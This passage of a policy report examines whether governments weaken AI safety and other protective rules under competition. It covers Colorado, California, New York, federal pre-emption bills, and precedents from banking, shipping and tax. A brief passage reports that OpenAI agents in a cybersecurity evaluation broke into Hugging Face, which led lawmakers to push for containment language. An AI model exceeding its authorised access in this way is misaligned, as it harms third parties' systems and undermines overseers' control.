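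Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and on 14 May Polis signed a replacement that both chambers had passed by large majorities. The replacement drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk management and impact assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). From 1 January 2027, companies must instead tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

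Suppose hiring software gives lower rankings to applicants from one part of Denver. The 2024 law would have required the employer to look for such patterns in advance. Under the new law, a rejected applicant can ask for a review, but she may never find out that hundreds of her neighbours were also rejected. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but it is hard to use without evidence of a pattern.

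Colorado replaced its 2024 law for several reasons. Many people in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Even supporters thought the first law needed work. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both versions, said "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). A federal lawsuit also puts a state under pressure, whether or not any company is thinking of leaving.

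The replacement law may also have little force at first. An order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) bars the attorney general from pursuing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order ties the deadline for that request to the state's final rules, which the attorney general need not adopt until January, although Davis Wright Tremaine expected xAI to file by 11 June.

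xAI has had less success in Minnesota. On 7 May 2026 the state enacted its own ban on nudification by AI, with 197 legislators in favour and one against. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect, and a judge refused twice to block it. A company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, the judge reasoned, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Minnesota banned one abuse that hardly any business wants to defend. Colorado had asked for assessments from ordinary employers, banks and insurers, so xAI had many allies there.

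### California and New York settle on disclosure

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled, and the state could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Newsom objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

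The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that the bill was vetoed for covering only large models, because Newsom would have been even less likely to sign one that covered small models too. Mowshowitz thought the likelier reasons were lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions and concern for the industry. This is a guess about motives, but it became more plausible a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53, a successor that also concentrates on large developers but leaves out the liability provisions and the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

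SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone, according to the National Law Review. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

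The law's enforcement is largely untested. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the allegation. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December only after legislators promised changes, which became law on 27 March 2026. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, where the original law allowed $10 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The ceiling for repeat violations is now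 $3 million, also a tenth of what it was. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the main duties, the maximum first penalty fell from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%.

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's amended law mostly copies California's and adds some duties of its own, including on ownership disclosure and incident response, so New York did not undercut California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company that must obey both laws saves money if they match, even if neither is lenient. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI bill too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

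*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states. The strictest bills failed, and the modest ones that became law match what the industry already does. Developers have little reason to fight such a law or relocate to avoid it. The law protects the public mainly by making it harder for a developer to drop its own precautions later, when a rival is close behind.

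### Washington tries to override the states

Congress could relax all these state laws at once by pre-empting them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Later that year Republicans gave up on adding a block on these laws to the annual defence bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

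President Trump then acted alone, ordering federal agencies on 11 December 2025 to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies have to persuade a court, as they are trying to do in Colorado.

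The next proposals would have pre-empted state laws in exchange for imposing federal duties on developers. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws on how companies develop models, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have had to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, which the draft defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

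Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the more technical objection that the draft relied on tests and certified assessors that did not exist yet and could take years to create. Pre-emption could start at once, so the state laws would be gone before anything replaced them.

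The sponsors narrowed the pre-emption over the next seven weeks and introduced the frontier part in July as the FRONTIER Act. Public Knowledge, an internet-rights group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version, according to Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still wanted changes and complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

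The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, may be at least as strict as the state AI safety laws it would displace. It would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer that published its safety framework ten days late could owe up to $10 million under the bill, compared with $1 million in California if the state treated the delay as a single violation. Licensed outside organisations would also check the largest developers. But states could no longer add duties that Congress had overlooked.

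In September three senators were negotiating a stronger bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to appeal in court. It would also override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that nobody had published the bill's text. House plans in November would instead keep stronger state laws.

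None of these proposals has displaced a state law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee that month (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

### How much of this was competition

| Measure | What happened | Kind of change | Part played by competition |
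|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Start moved by 16 and 12 months | Delay | Some, along with missing standards |
| EU nudification ban | Applies from December 2026 | Strengthening | None apparent |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Postponed, then replaced by a weaker law | Delay, then repeal and narrowing | Some, along with complexity and a federal lawsuit |
| California's frontier rules | Strict bill vetoed, disclosure law in force | Strengthening, by less than first proposed | Probably some in the veto |
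| New York's RAISE Act | Penalties cut by 90% before the start | Narrowing of a new law | Little; mainly a wish to match California |
| Federal pre-emption | Bills and drafts only | None so far | Prominent in the arguments, often about China |

The California and New York measures are weaker than their first drafts, but they give people more protection than they had in 2024. Before California's SB 53, no state required frontier developers to disclose their safety practices in a standard form. Colorado's measure looks like a retreat from both its first draft and the previous law, though not from the rules in place before 2024.

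Little of this resembles the race over credit cards, in which states lifted their interest caps one after another. Colorado's law was the first of its kind, so no neighbour had a similar law to relax. Polis complained about a patchwork of state laws, which is a problem even if every state is equally strict. Colorado was more like a government that acts alone and worries about the cost. The EU's case fits the race theory better, since Draghi compared the EU directly with the United States, but the missing standards were also a real problem.

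Federal pre-emption would end any competition between states to attract developers with lighter rules. But it could weaken protection in every state if Congress set the national standard with competition from China in mind.

### Developers that ask for rules

Some of the companies that these laws cover now want stricter ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments and testing by outsiders, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a developer with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

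Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. At the time, Musk's xAI was fighting laws in two states. The positions are compatible, since a company can want one rule that binds all its rivals and still resist a state law it considers badly designed. But Musk's support for a slowdown does not mean xAI would accept whatever Congress wrote.

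David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Costly risk assessments could favour established laboratories, but the waiting period is harder to explain as capture, because it would hold back whichever laboratory has the strongest model and give the others time to catch up.

Foreign rivals might also catch up. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two or three months of that lead. If American developers had to wait before each of the next three generations, they would lose six to nine months, perhaps the whole lead. The loss would be smaller to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, because the delays would slow them too. Still, the risk of losing the lead explains why people who favour the plan also want other countries to join.

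Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

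Those absences matter more than the number of signatures. Almost every frontier developer is American or Chinese, so the countries that signed have few of their own to restrain. The promises are also so loose that a signatory would lose little by keeping them even if its rivals did not. The promises may still be useful, because a shared warning about an incident helps every laboratory that receives it.

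### Whether older rules are a good guide

Evidence about pollution permits and interest caps is relevant to AI safety laws only if the same forces act on both, and in part they plainly do. xAI fought over air permits in Southaven and over AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota. Within three months, the Justice Department tried to join two of those cases on xAI's side, citing national security both times. Governments are also warned that AI rules will drive companies elsewhere, as they were warned about credit card interest caps.

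The main reason to doubt that governments will relax AI safety laws to attract investment is that a resulting catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, would also harm their own people. South Dakota, by contrast, could lift its cap on interest rates because residents of other states would pay most of the cost.

That should restrain large countries more than small ones. Suppose relaxing a safety rule adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world 10,000 units, an expected loss of 100, and brings the country 12 units of diverted investment and 5 of new investment, as in the earlier example. A country that would suffer a quarter of the harm expects to lose 25 and gain 17, so it keeps the rule. A country that would suffer 1% of the harm expects to lose 1 and gain the same 17, so it relaxes the rule, even though the world expects to lose 100 and gains only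 the 5 units of new investment.

California passed SB 53, even though this reasoning implies it should have no frontier law. It has about 0.5% of the world's people, so its share of the expected loss would be half a unit. Its legislators may care about people outside the state, or they may have doubted that developers would leave. The second explanation is plausible because developers would gain so little by moving. New York's law, for instance, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer that moved its offices to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its customers in New York.

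Frontier laws also affect few companies. Stan reported that Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models the Senate bill would cover. Colorado's first law, by contrast, covered any business that used AI to hire, lend or insure. The Reason Foundation cites an estimate that a similar California rule would cost each company about $20,000 in its first year. That is a real expense for a firm with 30 employees, though trivial for OpenAI, and every legislator's district has many such small firms. But each frontier developer can offer or withhold billions in investment, so a threat from one of them carries more weight.

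The companies' requests for rules are weaker evidence than they seem. Polluters and card lenders also sometimes wanted uniform rules, and an industry may support regulation in general but oppose specific rules. But frontier developers have a reason to want regulation that those industries mostly lacked. If each developer believes that the race is dangerous and that stopping alone would only give a rival the lead, a law can restrain all of them at once, which they cannot do themselves.

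The older cases are therefore a fairly good guide to laws like Colorado's and to the EU's high-risk duties, which burden many firms to prevent harms spread thinly over many people. Governments have delayed or weakened both. Konisky's survey is the most useful precedent for frontier laws. No government has yet repealed such a law, but California's veto and New York's smaller penalties fit a pattern of governments keeping new protections weak from the start out of concern for industry.

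### Rules made after incidents

Several events in 2026 made AI risks look less theoretical. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month later, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

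The shift began before the break-in, however. President Trump ordered voluntary reviews of new frontier models at the beginning of June, and the Great American AI Act appeared days later. By September, Ted Cruz, who had warned against "European-style regulations", was negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model. He said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, so AI's growing capabilities may have changed his mind more than any single incident did.

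Incidents have led to laws fastest when the victims were easy to identify. Early in 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced about three million sexualised images, according to an estimate quoted by Minnesota's attorney general. Minnesota had a ban by May, and the EU had one by July. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed few people directly, and by mid-September neither chamber of Congress had voted on a bill in response.

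AI safety laws are too new to show whether they will last, but the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis are old enough. In 2010 Congress imposed stricter supervision on US banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, was among the banks that got lighter treatment, and it failed in March 2023. Britain kept its tougher supervisors but told them in 2023 to support competitiveness as well. The 2009 US limits on credit card fees have survived better, perhaps because cardholders would notice a new charge on their next bill.

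In 2018, legislators changed which banks had to follow the rules, which drew far less attention than repealing them would have. The frontier AI laws in California and New York could be weakened in a similar way through their $500 million revenue threshold. Raising it to $5 billion would leave every duty on the books but exempt some developers of powerful models from the strictest ones.

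## What has kept protective rules in place when countries compete

A legislature that weakens its own rule within a few years of passing it, as Congress did with its 2010 bank rules, may have been sincere at the time. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a government with fixed aims and full knowledge of the effects of its decisions can have good reason to abandon its own best plan.

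"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build. The government then pays for the dams, although its aims haven't changed, because keeping the flood plain empty is no longer an option.

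A mobile investor can put a government in the same position. In the two-country example, a rule is worth 15 to residents, and relaxing it brings investment worth 17. Suppose the investment is a single project that would be profitable even under the rule. If the company is sure the government never grants exemptions, it builds anyway, and residents have 82 (50 + 15 + 17). If it suspects the government would give in, it threatens to go elsewhere. Residents would then have 65 without the project or 67 without the rule, so the government grants the exemption. Residents end up with 15 less because the government was free to decide case by case.

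Binding promises also reduce a government's flexibility. If the company really couldn't build under the rule, a government that cannot make exceptions ends with 65 instead of 67. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), a summary of the work that won Kydland and Prescott the economics prize, mentions this drawback. It also describes the reverse problem, in which a government promises a tax cut to attract investment and withdraws it once companies have invested. A company that builds because a rule was relaxed takes a similar risk.

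According to the summary, which promises people believe depends on how institutions are designed. Governments have made protective rules harder to abandon by making market access conditional on them, agreeing on minimum standards with rival countries, and giving power to courts and regulators that ministers cannot easily overrule.

### Selling to California and Europe

A company can escape a rule on products only by giving up customers. The political scientist David Vogel described the effect of this in *Trading Up* (1995). Congress has let California set its own car-emission limits since 1967 because of the smog in Los Angeles, and other states have been free to adopt them since 1977. Carmakers developed cleaner cars because they did not want to lose California's buyers.

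Once carmakers had paid for the technology to meet California's emissions limits, they had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere. Some even benefited, because competitors had to catch up. German carmakers that already fitted catalytic converters for the American market supported strict European limits in the 1980s, while French and Italian makers of small cars opposed them. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to roughly California's level. Vogel called this spread of stricter rules the "California effect".

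Fredriksson and Millimet found that states did not follow California more than any other state. This need not contradict Vogel, because the California effect concerns products, while Fredriksson and Millimet measured what manufacturers spent on controlling pollution from their plants, which can move.

A large market can stop companies from leaving over a protective rule, but a higher level of government can still override the rule. California's market is large enough to influence carmakers, yet in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling federal permission for the state's newest vehicle rules, including one that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. California sued.

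Anu Bradford named the European version the "Brussels effect" and described the conditions it requires. The market must be large, and its government must be willing and able to enforce strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe.

The EU also uses access to its market to influence other governments. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to another country only if the European Commission has judged that country's protection "essentially equivalent". ITIF counted 16 such decisions in force in January 2026. Japan had to adopt extra rules for data arriving from the EU to get its decision. Britain's decision has an expiry date. A government that loosens its privacy law too far could therefore lose the free transfer of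 data from the EU, which its companies value.

The EU's standard for transferring personal data abroad protects Europeans better than it protects anyone else. Japan's extra rules cover data from the EU, which leaves its parliament freer to loosen the rules for Japanese people's data, as it did in July. If the EU relaxes the GDPR, the standard that other countries must meet to receive its data will also fall.

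### Ships that have to enter a port

A shipowner can register a ship in a country the ship never visits, and that country becomes responsible for enforcing safety and labour rules on board. Many owners have chosen these "flags of convenience" for their low taxes and light supervision. South Dakota's banks could similarly lend in New York under South Dakota's rules, but ships have to enter other countries' ports, where local inspectors can board them.

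In 1982, European governments began coordinating these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which now has 27 active members, including Canada. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and members can ban repeat offenders from all their ports. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults on the ship in 9,879 of these inspections and detained it in 688, or 4.18%. Members banned ships 19 times.

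| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

The Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama, the best-known flags of convenience, account for about a third of all inspections. All three are on the organisation's "white list" of flags that perform well. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on that list. The worst results come from small registers. So competition for shipowners has not driven the largest registers to the lowest standards, probably because owners avoid a flag that gets their ships detained.

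It is harder to show that inspections prevent accidents. The Tokyo MoU, which does the same work in Asia and the Pacific, carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. It credits them with helping to eliminate substandard ships, and points to a falling casualty rate that is strongly correlated with the detention rate, according to WorldPorts' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But newer ships and better navigation equipment could also have reduced casualties, and the organisation is assessing its own work. In Europe the detention rate has risen from about 3% just before the pandemic. Inspectors choose ships by risk, so the rise could mean that ships are worse or that inspectors are better at finding bad ones.

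Port inspections work because a ship has to dock somewhere, an inspector can test a fire door by closing it, and members of the Paris MoU share their records, so an owner gains little by switching to another port. Inspections fail when a ship never docks, and the Paris MoU warns that substandard ships pass along its members' coasts without entering a port. It also warns that false flags and fraudulent certificates are becoming more common.

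#### AI models without a port

An AI company can run its model in one country and sell it in another over the internet, so inspectors can't check it at the border. But the company still needs customers, and a regulator can cut it off from them. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned four weeks later, after the company had added clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

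In January 2025 Italy's data protection regulator ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but people in Italy could still download the underlying model and run it themselves. Controls on sales don't stop such downloads, and downloadable models soon catch up with closed ones, so these controls would not keep a dangerous capability out of a country for long.

Bradford's last condition also causes difficulties, because the AI rules most likely to spread are the hardest to check. A company usually trains one model for the whole world, so a rule on training could spread as California's car limits did, but outsiders can't see how a company trains a model. They can easily check a rule on what the model may answer by asking it questions, but the company can filter answers differently in each country, so such a rule may not spread.

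Large data centres are much easier to observe because satellites can photograph them and their electricity use is hard to hide. An inspector inside could also count the chips, but would still not know what the company had trained on them or whether it had tested the result. Finding that out requires access to records and staff, which is one reason Dario Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside laboratories.

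Private certifiers may not be enough to enforce protective rules. Many flag countries let private organisations survey ships on their behalf, and the Paris MoU found that inspectors attributed more of the serious faults to these organisations in 2025 than in earlier years. Port inspectors can catch such faults because they check the ship as well as its certificate. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, someone would similarly have to check the work of the licensed organisations that check AI developers.

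### Bank capital rules agreed among rivals

A bank's capital is the money from its shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks with less capital can earn more per share in good years, so banks complain when foreign rivals are allowed to hold less. In the 1980s, after several Latin American countries stopped paying their debts, American regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, but American banks objected that their Japanese competitors held much less.

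The United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard for bank capital in 1987, and other governments worried that the two would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. In 1988 the Basel Committee, then made up of banking authorities from 12 countries, adopted a common minimum. By the end of 1992, international banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A company loan of €100 million counted in full and so required €8 million of capital, while €100 million of mortgages counted for half and required €4 million.

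Average capital at large banks in the main member countries of the Basel Committee rose from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to a working group of the committee. Some banks would have raised capital anyway, because investors also wanted safer banks. Still, the 1988 Basel Accord met most of the conditions for a lasting agreement. It had few parties, supervisors could check compliance against banks' financial accounts, and a country that refused to join risked its banks' access to the two main financial centres.

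The newest version has fared worse. After the 2008 crisis, the committee wrote stricter rules, including some on losses from trading shares, bonds and derivatives.

| | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Trading rules from January 2025 | Postponed twice, to January 2027, then softened for three years |
| UK | New rules from July 2025 | Postponed to January 2026, then to January 2027 |
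| US | A 2023 proposal to raise large banks' requirements by 19% | A March 2026 proposal to lower them by 4.8% |

The American figures come from Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*. They are not fully comparable because the newer figure also includes changes to stress tests and to an extra charge on the largest banks. The proposal is not yet final. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision expected a vote by the end of the year.

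The EU and UK delays are the clearest case in this report of governments relaxing a rule because a rival had not adopted it. EU law lets the Commission postpone the trading rules for up to two years and soften them for up to three if other countries deviate. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) cites uncertainty and divergence "particularly in the US". The Bank of England attributed its last delay to uncertainty about American plans and to "competitiveness and growth considerations".

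Officials knew that the delays looked like competitive deregulation. Sam Woods, the Bank of England's deputy governor, had warned against a "race to the bottom" earlier in the same month as that delay, according to Zawya's *BoE delays Basel bank capital rules by one year*. When the EU postponed its rules for the second time, the responsible commissioner said that the EU "shall not participate in a race", as EUbusiness reported. They were probably sincere. Like the government in the flood-plain example, they preferred the strict rule but did not want to be the only ones keeping it.

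Bank capital standards have not collapsed. The EU has applied the Basel III rules, apart from those on trading, since January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. Canada and Japan adopted the trading rules without waiting for the United States. Even under its looser proposal, the Federal Reserve (2026) expects American banks to hold substantially more capital than before the financial crisis.

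The EU's clause may have made a strict rule easier to pass, because banks knew they would not have to bear it alone for long. But the relief lasts until the end of 2029, a term the Commission chose to give banks certainty. Even if American regulators adopted similar rules this month, European banks would still have three years of lighter treatment.

The Basel agreement had no penalty for a member that held back from implementing it. The Basel Committee cannot fine anyone, and in 2025 nobody was threatening to shut American banks out of London or Frankfurt. GlobalCapital's *Financial regulation at risk of fragmenting as US deviates from Basel* reported that regulators feared an earlier American retreat was starting a new era of international competition over financial rules.

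### A minimum tax that other countries can collect

The global minimum corporate tax penalizes countries that tax below the minimum by letting other countries collect the difference. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that companies with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. If a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country can collect the missing $10 million itself. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

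A government that keeps its rate at 5% therefore gives $10 million to another government without reducing the company's bill. This removes most of the reason to undercut other countries' rates, and nobody has to prove a violation or vote for a sanction. Ireland, which attracted many multinationals with a 12.5% rate, now expects the 15% rate to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

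The United States refused to let other countries tax its companies in this way and threatened them with a "revenge tax" (Accounting Times, 2026). In June 2025 the rich countries of the G7 agreed to exempt American corporate groups from the second and third steps, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026). All 147 countries and jurisdictions in the wider negotiations then accepted the exemption as part of a package described in the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025).

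Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, show how American law can collect less than the international minimum tax rules. Suppose an American company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in the first and nothing in the second. The international rules apply a 15% minimum to each country separately, so the company would owe another $15 for the second. American law adds the two countries together. At the same rate, the total minimum would be $30 on $200, and the company has already paid $20, so it would owe only $10 more. The actual American rate is also lower, between 12.6% and 14%.

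But the first step still applies to American companies, so Ireland and dozens of other countries can keep collecting the tax on profits earned there. Milin and Georges conclude that a "somewhat diluted" minimum has survived. Their view that much of the system remains intact has some credibility because they wrote for the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance and has every reason to emphasise the damage.

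#### Whether AI rules could work the same way

Governments could copy the tax agreement's design for AI. If a developer's home country did not test a new model, any country where the company sold it could test it and charge the company. The home country would then gain little by waiving its own tests. The difficulty is that missing tests are harder to measure than missing tax. A tax authority can calculate a $10 million shortfall from a company's accounts, but no one can calculate how much risk remains in a model that nobody has tested properly.

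An AI agreement might need fewer parties than the 1988 banking agreement, which had 12. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments, neither of which signed the Paris Call, could cover almost all frontier developers. But the United States and Britain could pressure Japan because Japanese banks wanted to do business in New York and London. China has little market access to withhold from American AI companies, which already do without most of the Chinese market. The absence of the United States would also weaken an AI agreement much more than it weakens the minimum tax, because Ireland can tax an American company's Irish profits but cannot inspect a laboratory in California.

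### Courts, regulators and people who notice a loss

A government can also bind itself at home. In an encyclopedia entry on Kydland, Henderson describes the US Constitution, enforced by independent judges, as one way to make promises credible. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU in a similar way on personal data. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down two successive arrangements for sending data to the United States because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough, although the Commission and the American government wanted to keep them. Both cases arose from complaints by Max Schrems, the founder of noyb.

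Courts can keep protective rules in place only if there is a higher law to apply and someone willing to sue. For AI safety, there is usually no such higher law. Judges can enforce a law on testing frontier models while it exists, but few constitutions would stop a legislature from repealing it. Companies can also use the courts to challenge protective rules, as xAI did when it sued Colorado.

Independent regulators have worked best in monetary policy. Partly because of Kydland and Prescott's research, New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro area gave control of interest rates to central banks with targets for price stability. Statisticians regularly publish inflation figures, so anyone can see whether a central bank has missed its target. AI safety has no comparable figure, so a regulator could become more lenient for years before anyone noticed.

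How well an independent regulator protects rules also depends on its instructions. The Bank of England supervises banks independently, but Parliament has told it to support competitiveness too, and it consulted the Treasury before delaying the Basel rules. Zawya reported that the British government had been pressing regulators to do more for growth. An AI regulator told to support both safety and competitiveness could relax a safety rule without breaking its mandate.

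Organised groups can protect a rule without special legal power if they know what they would lose. Data protection authorities opposed the narrower definition of personal data that EU governments rejected in October, and British authors and musicians helped stop the 2022 plan to let AI developers copy their work. Such groups have to keep watching for rejected proposals to return. South Korea's parliament dropped the working-hours exemption for chip researchers in January, but the exemption was back in government plans within months.

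The people who would benefit most from preventing an AI catastrophe cannot organise to defend protective rules, because nobody knows who the victims would be. No one suffers a visible loss on the day a company skips a test. Disclosure laws partly make up for this by letting employees, journalists and rivals compare a developer's conduct with its published safety framework.

### When the agreed minimum is a bad rule

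Devices that protect good rules, such as treaties, can also bind countries to rules they would be better off without. The more governments have to agree, the harder it is to correct such a mistake. The 1988 Basel accord treated lending to the governments of rich countries as free of risk, so banks needed no capital against Greek government bonds. In 2012 private holders of those bonds lost more than half of the bonds' face value. Yet the Commission's 2026 act sets the assumed chance of a government default to zero in one of its calculations, partly to match other countries' treatment.

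Minimum standards can also protect established companies. ITIF calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism" because poorer countries adopt costly rules they had no part in writing, and large Western companies can afford to comply more easily than local ones. On bank capital, the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed the looser American proposal as a replacement for the controversial 2023 one. If the earlier proposal was too strict, American regulators were correcting a mistake, and Britain and the EU lost little by waiting for them. The delays alone cannot show which account is right, because that depends on whether the extra capital would have been worth its cost.

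Supporters of minimum standards can reply that established companies often oppose them. Large American banks fought the 2023 proposal. Governments can also exempt smaller companies, as the tax agreement does and as California's frontier AI law does for its main duties. Exemptions address much of the worry about incumbents, but they don't help if the rule is also wrong for large companies.

Governments can schedule a review to correct rules that turn out to be mistaken. The tax agreement has one due by 2029. But companies then know when to ask for the next exemption, which brings back the problem the agreement was meant to solve. Governments can limit this by deciding in advance what the review will examine. The tax review, for instance, is supposed to look for increased profit-shifting to tax havens and serious risks to fair competition, so a country that wants a lower minimum would have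 to argue from that evidence and not only from the needs of its latest investor.
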